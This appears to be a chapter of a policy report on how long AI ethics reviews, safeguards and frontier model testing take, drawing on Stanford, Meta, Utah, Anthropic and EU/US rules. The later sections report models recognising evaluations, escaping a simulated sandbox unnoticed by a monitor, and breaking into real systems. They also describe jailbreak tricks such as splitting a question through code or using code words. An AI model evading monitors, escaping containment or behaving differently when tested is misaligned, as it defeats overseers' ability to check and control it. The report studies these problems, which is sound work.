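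DORA's measure of instability also misses many of the harms that AI safeguards should prevent. A release that crashes the furniture shop's website counts as a failure, but one that makes the assistant less helpful to older customers counts only if somebody notices and demands an immediate repair. A team could therefore do very well in the survey and still have poor safeguards.

### When AI shortens the coding

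GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, recently rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot coding agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer, Stephen Toub, did most of the work with AI agents, backed by a team, and produced more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. Toub estimated that the job took around $120,000 of AI use and about three weeks of his own time, and that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

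A review of fixed length takes up a larger share of a shorter project. The table shows how much a three-week review at the end would add to several projects. The GitHub project's length of about 14.5 weeks comes from InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), and the other real examples come from Engineer's Codex. None of these projects is known to have had such a review, so the figures in the last column are hypothetical.

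| Project | Length | Added by a three-week review at the end |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's rebuild without AI agents (Toub's estimate) | 1–2 years | 3–6% |
| The 40-week example | 40 weeks | 7.5% |
| GitHub's rebuild with AI agents | 14.5 weeks | 21% |
| Shopify's rebuild of its Shop app | 12 weeks | 25% |
| Rebuild of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs | 11 days | 191% |

The review takes no longer than before, but it now looks like the main obstacle. A manager who would have accepted a 3% delay may well refuse a 21% delay, even though a competitor gains the same three weeks in both cases. If rivals also finish coding sooner, those three weeks may matter more than before, because a rival could build a new feature in that time.

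Faster coding also removes the slack that lets an early review finish without delaying the launch. The furniture shop could fit its three-week privacy review alongside eight weeks of engineering. If AI agents help cut the engineering to two weeks and the writing of the help pages to one, the privacy review becomes the longest task before testing. Even if the review starts on the first day, the shop launches after five weeks, instead of the four it would need without the review. Early planning can no longer prevent the delay entirely, but it still helps, because a review that started after the coding would push the launch to week seven.

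Agents also speed up rework, which weakens the argument for finding faults early in ordinary code. If agents could do the eight weeks of rework in the 40-week example in one week, finding the fault early would no longer save any rework time. But agents can't speed up every correction. A bank that has trained a model on data it had no right to use may need its customers' permission, and better programming tools won't make customers reply sooner.

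Not every project will shrink as much as GitHub's. Engineer's Codex points out that rebuilding suits AI agents because the old program shows what the new one should do, although agents can miss its hidden behaviour. A new product has no old program to copy, so people still have to decide how it should work. In everyday work, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to a survey by the software company Atlassian reported in InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Engineering leaders said they spent more time than developers did managing and correcting AI output.

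The number of changes to check has grown at some companies. Spotify's monthly code changes more than doubled with AI, and the company then reviewed its controls on quality and reliability, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* describes a study in which the use of AI assistants was associated with 98% more merged pull requests (proposed changes that a team has accepted), while organisations' overall delivery stayed flat. Faros AI has a commercial interest in such measurements, but the pattern is what one would expect if checking had become the bottleneck. If the number of changes doubles and reviewers' total hours stay the same, they have half as much time to check each change.

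The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) had suggested a similar explanation for DORA's 2024 results, that the industry had "identified and elevated the wrong constraint". If writing code was never the bottleneck in most projects, writing it faster mainly lengthens the queue at the step that was.

Teams can avoid a long wait at the end by checking the work in smaller pieces as they go. GitHub's engineers replaced one component at a time, and people reviewed the changes while the company kept releasing new versions, 135 in all. In the Bun project, each change went through two adversarial reviews before it entered the shared code, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*

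That approach works well for faults that a reviewer can see in one piece of code, but less well for faults that appear only when the parts are combined. It also can't settle whether the furniture shop should store its customers' addresses at all. Someone with the authority to say no has to decide that, preferably before the agents start writing the code.

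## How long ethics, privacy and impact reviews take

The furniture shop can use an existing approach, privacy by design, to decide early whether its assistant may store addresses. Ann Cavoukian, who became Ontario's privacy commissioner, developed it in the 1990s. It means protecting personal data through the way engineers build a system, for example by having it collect less. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required a version of this since 2018. Ethics by design extends the idea to fairness, safety and other values.

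### What a team does at each stage

Two EU-funded research projects, SHERPA and SIENNA, developed a method called Ethics by Design for AI. The European Commission recommends it for the AI research it funds but does not require it. The method starts from six values: human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency and accountability. A project team turns these values into requirements for its system, then works through up to 63 tasks in six phases. The furniture shop examples below are invented.

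| Phase | Work for the team | At the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Check the system's purpose against the six values, and consider who might misuse it | Decide whether the assistant may refuse a refund by itself |
| Requirements | Assess the risks, write ethical requirements, and plan the tools and tests | Require that customers know they are talking to a machine |
| High-level design | Turn the requirements into functions and plan records that an auditor can read | Design a log of refund decisions that leaves out addresses |
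| Data | Treat the data as biased or incomplete until someone has tested them | Check whether the old chats include customers who write poor English |
| Development | Build the functions and document the choices | Program the log and the notice to customers |
| Testing | Check every requirement with a wide range of users | Ask customers whether they noticed the notice |

The method's developers hope the last phase will be a formality, because the team should have found any problems by then. That seems too optimistic for a language model, given faults like the invented refund policy. They are more convincing about features such as readable logs, which would be very difficult to add at the end because they involve so many parts of a system.

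Raper and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *EKIP*, suggest holding workshops at the start of a project with the people the system will affect. In their example, a team wants to predict diabetes from people's diets, and a patient points out that diets can be healthy on some days and not on others. The developers learn from this short conversation that the tool must cope with changing diets. Raper and Coeckelbergh also warn that nobody can know a system's full impact until it is in use.

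The developers of ethics by design answer the complaint that it is cumbersome by saying that even half a percent of a project lasting several person-years could amount to weeks or months. That estimate is too high, since five person-years is about 9,200 hours, and half a percent of that is 46 hours, or little more than a week. Spread over 63 tasks, 46 hours allows about 44 minutes for each, including the bias tests. A team would have to skip many of the tasks or spend well over half a percent of the project on them. The developers advise allowing extra time in a first project, while the organisation learns the method, but they do not report timing a team that used it.

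### Stanford's review of research proposals

Stanford University has tried a much lighter review. Researchers who win a grant from its AI institute can't receive the money until they complete the Ethics and Society Review. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year, which covered 41 proposals.

Researchers write a statement, usually about a page long, on the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. At least two academics from different fields read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which researchers must reply before it recommends funding. The teams behind all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones had to reply, three of them more than once. The panel eventually supported every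 project.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the small grants and heard back from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to submit again. However, 37% of those who hadn't needed to reply to the panel would submit again only if required. People who disliked the review may have ignored the survey, and a few had applied partly because the grant came with an ethics review. In follow-up interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a concrete change. Six more expected to make changes later, since their projects had barely begun.

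The only figure for researchers' effort comes from an engineer who recalled that the team decided to "sit down and spend two hours" thinking of ways its technology could be misused. Bernstein and colleagues do not report how many hours the panel spent. With two readers each, 41 proposals need at least 82 readings, not counting meetings or replies. If each reading took an hour (an invented figure), that would be about two weeks of full-time work, divided among busy academics.

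They don't report the elapsed time either. The institute had to add time to its grant schedule for the review, so the review caused some delay. But it came before most of the research, when changes were easy to make. One researcher said the panel's concerns might have changed the project if the team had not already collected its data.

### Two months for a hospital tool

Stanford Health Care, the university's hospital system, puts clinical AI through a much heavier review, which it calls a FURM assessment (for "fair, useful and reliable" models). Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024), in *Standing on FURM ground*, describe three stages:

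- **What and why:** staff simulate how useful the tool would be, project its finances and interview people about ethical problems.
- **How:** they plan how to test the tool and fit it into the hospital's computers and daily work.
- **Impact:** they plan trials and monitoring. A trial can start silently, with the model running but nobody acting on its results.

The team had enough staff to finish one stage of one assessment a month, with two under way at any time. Under Little's law, a rule about queues, the average number of jobs in progress equals the number finished per month multiplied by the months each one takes, so each stage takes about two months. This figure comes from a staffing plan based on estimated task times, not from records of how long past assessments took.

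The plan also shows how a queue could form. Only two of the first six tools passed the first stage. If that rate holds and each tool that passes needs both later stages, a team that finishes twelve stages a year can take on about seven new tools and see two or three through to use. The hospital wanted three to five. A project team that asks for its review in the first week will still wait if the reviewers are busy with another tool. Hospital leaders discuss the first-stage reports only once a month, so a report that just misses a meeting waits another four weeks.

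Ethics accounts for only part of this time, because the reviewers also ask whether a tool is worth buying. At least three of the four tools that did not go ahead had poor financial prospects. One would have helped only about 150 patients a year. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate that integrating a single AI model into a hospital's work costs more than $200,000, so a review that stops a poor project can save far more effort than it takes.

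Stanford HEAL-AI Lab's *Our Process* sets a 30-day target for the ethics assessment, which a small team carries out. The team interviews eight to ten people, including the tool's developers, its users and patients. It also runs a patient focus group, then asks patients and outside experts to check the draft report. The rest of the first stage can go on at the same time, so the ethics work may add little to the two months.

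The lab hasn't published how often it meets the 30-day target. According to Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care*, the lab's directors and two patients wrote after a year that involving patients had not compromised "the timeliness of assessments". That is encouraging, but they all run or take part in the process, and they give no figures.

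### Legal time limits and disputed costs

Under the GDPR, an organisation must carry out an impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. If it can't reduce the risk enough, it must consult the data protection regulator. The regulator has eight weeks to respond, can take six more for a complicated case, and can pause the deadline while it waits for information.

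If the furniture shop needed such a consultation and requested it on the first day, an eight-week wait would fit alongside the engineering, but a 14-week wait would move the launch from week ten to at least week 14. These limits apply to the regulator, and most of the work comes earlier, in the assessment itself. The GDPR sets no time limit for the assessment, which might be a short document for a simple system or a long investigation for a complicated one.

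Arguments about the EU's AI Act have mostly been about money. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that for a high-risk system costing about €170,000, compliance would add €6,000–7,000 and verification another €3,000–7,500, a total increase of 5–9%. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often opposes regulation of technology, estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years.

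Both estimates drew on a cost study by CEPS, a Brussels research institute. CEPS researchers objected that the think tank had applied the extra cost far too widely, because the main duties cover only high-risk systems and many companies already do some of the work. The think tank's point about small firms was stronger. The study estimated that a company with no quality-management system would pay €193,000–330,000 to set one up, which is a great deal for a firm selling one product. Both sides were forecasting companies' spending before the law had passed.

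None of these figures measures delay. At an assumed €50 an hour, €7,000 pays for 140 hours of work. That would take one person three and a half weeks, but four people might finish within a week.

### Ways to shorten a review

The simplest way to save time is to review fewer systems. Callahan and colleagues wrote that every AI system proposed for the hospital needs a FURM assessment, but *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Stanford has a process for deciding when one is necessary. Software that transcribes a video meeting, for example, doesn't need one.

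Sorting by risk means someone has to judge a system before anyone has studied it. A transcription tool may be harmless in a budget meeting but much riskier in a discussion of a patient's illness. Bernstein and colleagues thought a first sort by staff or junior researchers could halve the number of proposals their academics read. Yet the academics had raised new risks in 18 of the 25 small proposals they passed without asking for a reply. With a quick sort, the same projects might have passed without some of that advice.

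Reviewers can also keep a case under review but ask fewer questions about it. When Stanford's hospitals wanted GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, the FURM team reviewed only the ethics so that a pilot could start, and skipped the financial projections and the simulation. This seems sensible, as long as someone returns to the skipped questions before the pilot becomes permanent.

A standing approval covers many uses at once. Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026) describes how, after ChatGPT appeared, Stanford Health Care built a secure version for all its staff. They could experiment without asking permission each time, while the hospital monitored their use. Such an approval works well for a risk that every use shares, such as leaking patients' records to an outside company, but it does much less about the risk that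 a doctor will believe a wrong answer, because that depends on what the doctor asked.

Templates save reviewers from designing each review from scratch. Stanford HEAL-AI Lab's *Resources* includes free sample reports, a form for analysing interviews and a sheet for tracking them. Another hospital could use these to start its first review sooner, but it would still have to find and interview ten people. A social scientist who went through Stanford's review of research proposals wanted more guidance but worried that statements would become "template-y". Researchers may finish in ten minutes if they copy last year's answer without thinking about the question.

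Some organisations place an ethicist within the development team. *Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics* (Tigard, 2025) says these partnerships often last for months. A developer can then get an answer over lunch instead of waiting for a committee. Tigard tells developers, "We're not here to police you", which probably makes them more willing to talk. But an ethicist who has spent months helping a team may find it hard to tell managers that the product shouldn't launch. Tigard argues that companies don't need to "drastically slow down development in every domain", but offers no measurements.

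### Meta's instant decisions

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. People had done almost all of its privacy and integrity reviews, and a product team could not release a change to billions of users until the reviewers approved it. Under the plan, a product team would in most cases fill in a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and what it had to do about them. The team itself would then confirm that it had met the requirements.

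Meta disputes part of this account. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, said in an interview covered by IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach* that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said people write the rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and the system applies them. Anything the system flags or the rules don't cover goes to a person. Meta also told Allyn and Bond it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, although the documents showed it was also considering automation for youth risk and AI safety.

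Even if Sherman is right, the result depends on what the product team writes in the questionnaire. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He had seen earlier self-assessments become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". If a team doesn't realise that its new feature reveals where teenagers live, it won't report the problem, and the system can't apply the relevant rule.

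Suppose the system approves 900 changes and 2% of them, or 18, have a serious problem (these figures are invented). If auditors check a random tenth of the approvals and catch every problem in the changes they check, they will find about two of the 18.

Automation could still make the reviews better. If Meta kept all its reviewers and gave them a tenth of the cases, they could spend ten times as long on each. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thinks a company that wants both speed and quality has to use more AI, with people checking it. Whether the reviews improve depends largely on whether Meta uses the time it saves to examine hard cases or to launch products faster.

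Allyn and Bond report that competition from TikTok, OpenAI, Snap and others was one reason for Meta's wider push to move faster with AI. A former employee called the change close to "self-defeating", because outsiders examine every Meta launch and regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously. Neither Meta nor its critics have published how long the old reviews took, or how many problems the old and new systems each missed.

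### Prescribing while the checks continue

An organisation can also start using a system before checks are finished, as long as it limits the damage a mistake can do. Utah is trying this with an AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments to adults. Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) reports that the service has three stages of physician review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the details.

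For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician checks its decisions every day. After that, physicians check a sample every week. The pilot ends in October 2027.

Practising physicians, dermatologists and state officials reviewed the system's design before Utah approved it. The system is narrow because it can choose only from approved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne. Nolla Health says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. At that rate, they would still disagree in up to 20 of 500 cases, though some of those disagreements may be differences of opinion between doctors.

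The number of patients in each stage limits what the physicians can learn. The table gives the chance that they see a fault at least once, assuming they recognise it. It includes a stage of 250 cases because Utah chose that number for an earlier pilot.

| Cases checked | Fault affects 1 patient in 100 | Fault affects 1 patient in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 250 | 92% | 22% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

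The first stage therefore catches common mistakes well but is poor at catching rare ones. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, which a patient can stop using, but not for a system whose rare mistakes kill people. A stage that covers a fixed number of patients also ends sooner if they sign up faster, and the physicians may then move on before slow side effects appear.

The earlier pilot, run by the company Doctronic, started in January 2026 and renews existing prescriptions for conditions such as diabetes. Physicians check the first 250 renewals for each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board sent a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL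 and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) shows that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter and that the state answered it the next day. The incidents reported so far ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients, according to Hooper Lundy, and Utah later approved more pilots.

A company that releases a system in stages gives up some control over its schedule, because a bad result in the first stage should stop the second. It may also face legal questions that a pilot can't settle. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, notes that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

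### Early, easy or shallow

A one-day review may be quick because it came at the right time, because the case was simple or because the reviewer missed most of the problems. None of the organisations described here has published data that would distinguish between these explanations.

In 26 of 35 small proposals, the Stanford research panel raised risks that the researchers hadn't mentioned, so two readers and a one-page statement were enough to find some of what was missing. But raising a risk is much easier than reducing it, and most of the researchers interviewed couldn't yet point to a resulting change. Bernstein and colleagues suggest sending the same proposal to different panels to see whether they give similar feedback. If a second panel regularly finds serious risks that the first missed, the first panel's reviews are probably shallow.

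An average can also hide the delay that matters most. If 90 out of 100 reviews are instant and the ten for the riskiest products take eight weeks, the average is less than a week, and the company can truthfully say that its reviews are quick. Those ten products may be where the company should spend the time, but that will not reassure a team trying to release one of them before a competitor does.

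An organisation could test whether early review saves time by recording when each review started, how many hours the reviewers worked and how long anyone else had to wait for them. It would also need to count the faults found later, because a fast review may have missed them. Ideally it would choose at random which of several similar, low-risk projects to review early, so that well-run teams don't skew the comparison.

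Until someone does this, the claim that the delay is small is more plausible for a light review of a plan than for a thorough review of a system that affects people's health. If a clinic worked to the furniture shop's original timetable, a two-month assessment could run almost entirely alongside the eight weeks of engineering. On the shorter timetable that AI agents might allow, the assessment would delay the launch from week four to about week eleven.

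## How much time technical safeguards and model testing need

Hospital reviewers can start assessing an AI tool before it is finished because they mostly study plans and interview people. A company that trains a frontier model can also start much of its safety work early, but some of its most important checks require the finished model, and others depend on a research result that nobody has yet.

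| Safety work | Examples | When it can start | What would make it finish sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel work | Training filters, writing tests, securing the computers that store the model | Before or during training | An earlier start |
| Tests of the finished model | Measuring dangerous abilities, having experts attack the safeguards, retesting after a fix | After the last major change to the model | More access, computing power and staff, up to a point |
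| Unsolved research | Proving that a model behaves the same when it detects no test | At any time, but with no known end | Possibly nothing that one company can buy |

The claim that safety work causes only a small delay fits well only for work done in parallel with training. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months, so a team that builds filters during that time can often finish before training ends. Tests of the finished model can't start until then, so they add to the time before release, and good planning can shorten them but not remove them. Unsolved research can't be scheduled, because a company may set aside three months for it and know little more at the end.

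### What it costs to filter every conversation

A filter is a smaller AI model that reads users' requests and the main model's answers, and stops exchanges that look dangerous. Anthropic trains its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, on artificial examples based on a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. Most of this work doesn't need the finished model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared filters guarding two different Claude models. They doubted that the difference between the models mattered much, because the system's strength depends mainly on the filters.

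*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, describes a prototype filter that outside testers attacked for an estimated 4,720 hours. None found a single method that got detailed answers to all the forbidden questions, but the prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. A company that discovered the 44% problem a week before launch would have had to choose between launching with that refusal rate and launching without the filter.

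The improved version needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone, so the same computers can handle about 19% fewer requests for as long as the filters run. This doesn't delay a launch, but a company short of computing power could find it harder to accept than a week's delay.

Cunningham and colleagues then found attacks that the older filters missed. Some attackers scattered parts of a dangerous question through a long piece of computer code, while others told the model to answer in code words, so the answer looked harmless on its own. In response, the researchers built a filter that reads each answer together with its question. It was harder to fool but cost about 50% more to run than the older ones.

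They reduce the compute needed by checking in two stages. A lightweight filter reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more thorough check. If the filter uses one unit of compute and the thorough check uses three, sending a tenth of the traffic to the second stage takes an average of 1.3 units per exchange, compared with three for checking everything thoroughly. The final design also uses probes, which add almost no compute because they are simple calculations on numbers the main model already produces while it writes.

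| Version | Ordinary requests refused | Computing power | Hours of human attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 44% | More than the improved version | About 4,720 |
| Improved version | 0.38 points more than without filters | 23.7% on top of the model's own | The testers attacked the prototype instead |
| Successor | 0.05% | One-fortieth of the costlier single filter's | More than 1,700 |

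If the older filters still added 23.7%, the successor would add about 1%, though this estimate is rough because the filters guarded different models. The successor's refusal rate comes from a trial on real traffic in which the filter flagged exchanges without blocking them. No attacker got the model it guarded to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

The probes use the least compute of any part of the successor system, but they depend the most on the finished main model because they read its internal numbers. This complicates the schedule a little. The team can collect examples and design the probes early, but it has to fit and check them again when the model changes.

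### The price of Anthropic's third safety level

These filters are an important part of Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The rules for releasing a model at this level mainly concern chemical and biological weapons, and attackers with fairly modest skills and money. Anthropic says it could put the safeguards in place on its own and at "reasonable costs", but warns that higher levels may need collective action.

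The judgement is credible for the filters, whose costs the researchers measured. It is harder to check for the rest of ASL-3, since Anthropic does not say how much money or how many weeks it considers "reasonable". The company also had a motive for both halves of its statement, since the first shows that its original policy worked and the second helps explain why it changed the policy.

ASL-3 is nevertheless good evidence that a frontier developer can add a serious safeguard without falling behind. It is poor evidence about the next level, because nobody yet knows how to protect a model from the best state hackers. A filter against amateurs needs better training examples and cheaper computing, and engineers know how to work on both.

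### Why testing a finished model takes weeks

Testers first need suitable access to the model. To find out how it could help a criminal who gets past its safeguards, they need a version with as few safeguards as possible, and preferably its written reasoning too. The developer has to provide this access without letting anyone steal the model, so it may need special computers or security checks on the testers.

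The testers must then get the model to perform as well as it can. A low score on a hacking test might mean that the model can't hack, or that the testers forgot to give it a tool that real hackers use. They may need to try different instructions, allow the model more time on each task, or train it a little further. They also have to look for software bugs that lowered the score.

One run of each test isn't enough, because a model can behave differently each time. The glossary of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), lists large samples, repeated runs under different conditions and detailed inspection of outputs among the signs of an accurate test. If a dangerous action occurs in one run out of 1,000, testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

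Suppose a test has 200 tasks, and testers run each one ten times under each of three sets of conditions. If each of the 6,000 runs takes two hours, the runs take five days when testers can do 100 at once and 25 days when they can do only 20 (all these figures are invented).

After a test, someone has to check whether the model cheated to get its score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built an automated monitor to detect cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times because it raised false alarms, and compared it with examples that people had identified. AISI still warns that the monitor may miss some cases. One of AISI's hacking tests was impossible to solve because of a mistake in its set-up.

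Hard tests can also require expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking test, based on serious unpublished software flaws. Canal would have had to buy the flaws for $50,000–100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty would cost $1–2 million, not including the cost of running the test.

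Human experts now take longer to break safeguards because the safeguards have improved. AISI's experts once needed only minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules. With a later generation they needed several hours, about 40 times as long, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attack on their more expensive single filter took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for similar attacks on the older filters. A tester with only a 40-hour week would probably have missed that attack and overstated the safeguard's strength.

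Finally, the developer has to fix what the testers find, and the testers have to check the fix. Suppose a round of tests takes three weeks, a fix takes one, and each round has a 30% chance of finding a serious fault. The expected time is then about 4.7 weeks, although 70% of models pass in three. A company that schedules exactly three weeks has no time to fix and retest the model, so if testers find a fault on the last day, the company must either delay the launch or release the model anyway.

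### Twenty business days or thirty days

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the same Code of Practice is the most useful official guide to how long testing should take. Companies can follow the Code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most advanced general-purpose models. The chapter requires them to allow test teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most risks and methods.

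The 20 days are therefore not a fixed minimum, though a company that allows only five may have to justify that. The same provision of the Code requires companies to give outside evaluators adequate time, so the 20-day example applies to them too. A company can do without outside evaluators if its model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed a full assessment, or if it searches early and can't find qualified people. The Code's example of such a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days, which is separate from the time for testing.

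The United States has a voluntary window of similar length. The June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed officials to design a framework through which developers could give the government early access to certain models.

| | EU Code of Practice | US executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Time | At least 20 business days (about 28 calendar days), as an example | Up to 30 calendar days |
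| Testers | The developer's team and usually outside evaluators | The federal government |
| Which models | The most advanced general-purpose models | Models with advanced hacking abilities |
| Dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and others | Mainly cyberattacks |
| Deadline for the work | Before the model goes on the EU market | Before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners |
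| Legal force | A voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Voluntary, with no licence or approval required |

The two periods are nearly equal, but the European figure describes enough time for a competent test, while the American one is an upper limit, so a developer could give the US government three days and still comply with the framework. The American figure seems to have come more from bargaining than from measurement. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

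The public could wait longer than 30 days. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that a public release usually comes after the trusted partners' period of access. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the government's window.

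However, the government's 30 days can overlap with other tests. If a company already spends 28 days on its own tests and gives officials access on the first of them, the government's tests add at most two days. They add the full 30 only if the company would otherwise have released the model immediately. The European example includes design and debugging, which a team can largely do on an earlier version. If that work takes eight of the 20 working days, only 12 remain for the finished model.

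### Testing while the model is still training

Hobbhahn argues for testing models during training because a capable model can do harm before release. Testing during training would also change the schedule. Developers save copies of a model as training goes on, and testers can examine a copy while training continues, which adds no time unless they find a problem.

Official guidance and company practice already include parts of this. The European Commission's text requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points the developer sets in advance, such as a certain stage of development or amount of computing power. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review done before the company uses a model internally.

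If training continues while a developer tests a copy of the model, though, a thorough test that takes four weeks will give results that are four weeks out of date. That lag may be acceptable when abilities improve slowly, but not when a model might learn to break out of its test environment in the meantime. Stopping training until the results arrive would be safer, but the test would then delay development again.

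A sensible compromise is to run quick tests often and stop training only if they show a sudden rise in a dangerous ability. The final model still needs its own tests, because the last stages of training can change which requests it refuses and how it responds to instructions. With a month of earlier results, the testers can concentrate on what has changed.

### Models that recognise a test

People learn little from even a long test if the model behaves differently outside it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes several signs that this problem is getting worse. In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

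A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so the 96% figure does not show that the test failed. To try to measure the problem more directly, Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model treated a situation as a test and let that affect a concrete choice. It found such signs in 43% of the transcripts from one audit, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimated how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

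A model that suspects a test might be more careful, which would make it look safer than it is. It might also be more reckless because it thinks nothing is real. Anthropic's models had reason to think this when they broke into real systems, because they had been told they were in a simulation. The level of suspicion alone therefore doesn't show whether a test is too reassuring or too alarming.

Extra days help only if testers use them to change the test. They could make the situation more realistic, compare the results with real use, or alter the model's internal signals so that it no longer recognises the test and see whether it acts differently. Repeating a test that the model recognises only measures more precisely how it behaves when it recognises a test, which may differ from how it behaves in real use. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a highly capable model hasn't noticed a test, so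 this part of testing is now an open research problem.

It is also getting harder for companies to make up for weaker tests by monitoring models after release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the AISI researchers expected. In one experiment, the researchers had models try to escape from a weak simulated sandbox (an isolated environment) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it actually made, according to 凤凰网, and earlier models did so in fewer than 15%.

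That figure comes from tests of a version without its usual safeguards. This version refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps. Monitoring still works, especially for harm that takes a lot of reasoning, but it is a weaker reason to shorten the tests than it was a year ago.

### A laboratory trial that newer models overtook

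Newer models overtook Anthropic's laboratory trial on biological risk, which shows that a test can take too long even when there is no launch date to meet. Such a trial can show whether people are able to carry out an experiment, which quick tests of knowledge can't. A person following a model's instructions may still contaminate the sample or misread the result.

If a trial takes nine months and the company releases a better model every three months, the tested model will be three releases old by the time the trial ends.

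A test result from an older model can still be useful if it shows a danger. If last year's model gave people substantial help with dangerous work, this year's stronger model probably gives at least as much, unless its safeguards have improved. A reassuring result becomes outdated much sooner, because the newer model may have gained the ability that its predecessor lacked. Slow trials are therefore less suited to proving that a model is safe, which a company usually needs to do before a launch, than to proving that it is dangerous.

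Anthropic avoided waiting for an answer by acting as if the risk were high and applying its ASL-3 safeguards. Low-overhead filters matter most in this situation. If a filter uses 1% of a model's computing power and blocks one request in 2,000, a company can reasonably use it on a model that may not need it, and the missing research then causes no delay.

Precaution can make it harder to persuade others to act, though. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a clear danger line would convince governments and rivals. Since it can't be certain whether its models have crossed that line, it has a weaker case for asking others to share the burden. Precaution also works only where a good safeguard exists, because a company can't protect a model from hackers it doesn't know how to stop.

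### Slower development or faster testing

People who want to slow down development can point to this trial. If models improve faster than researchers can study them, each result arrives too late, and the gap grows with every release. A single company cannot fix that by planning. Amodei's pacing proposal and Anthropic's warning that higher safety levels may need collective action both rest on this idea.

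The argument for slowing AI development is strong for research that has to happen in order, such as an experiment whose design depends on the last one. But researchers may not find the answer even with more time. A year's delay would be worth a lot if they were close to a reliable way of testing for hidden behaviour, and much less if they had no promising ideas. An agreement to slow down would therefore be easier to defend if it named the questions researchers should answer in the extra time.

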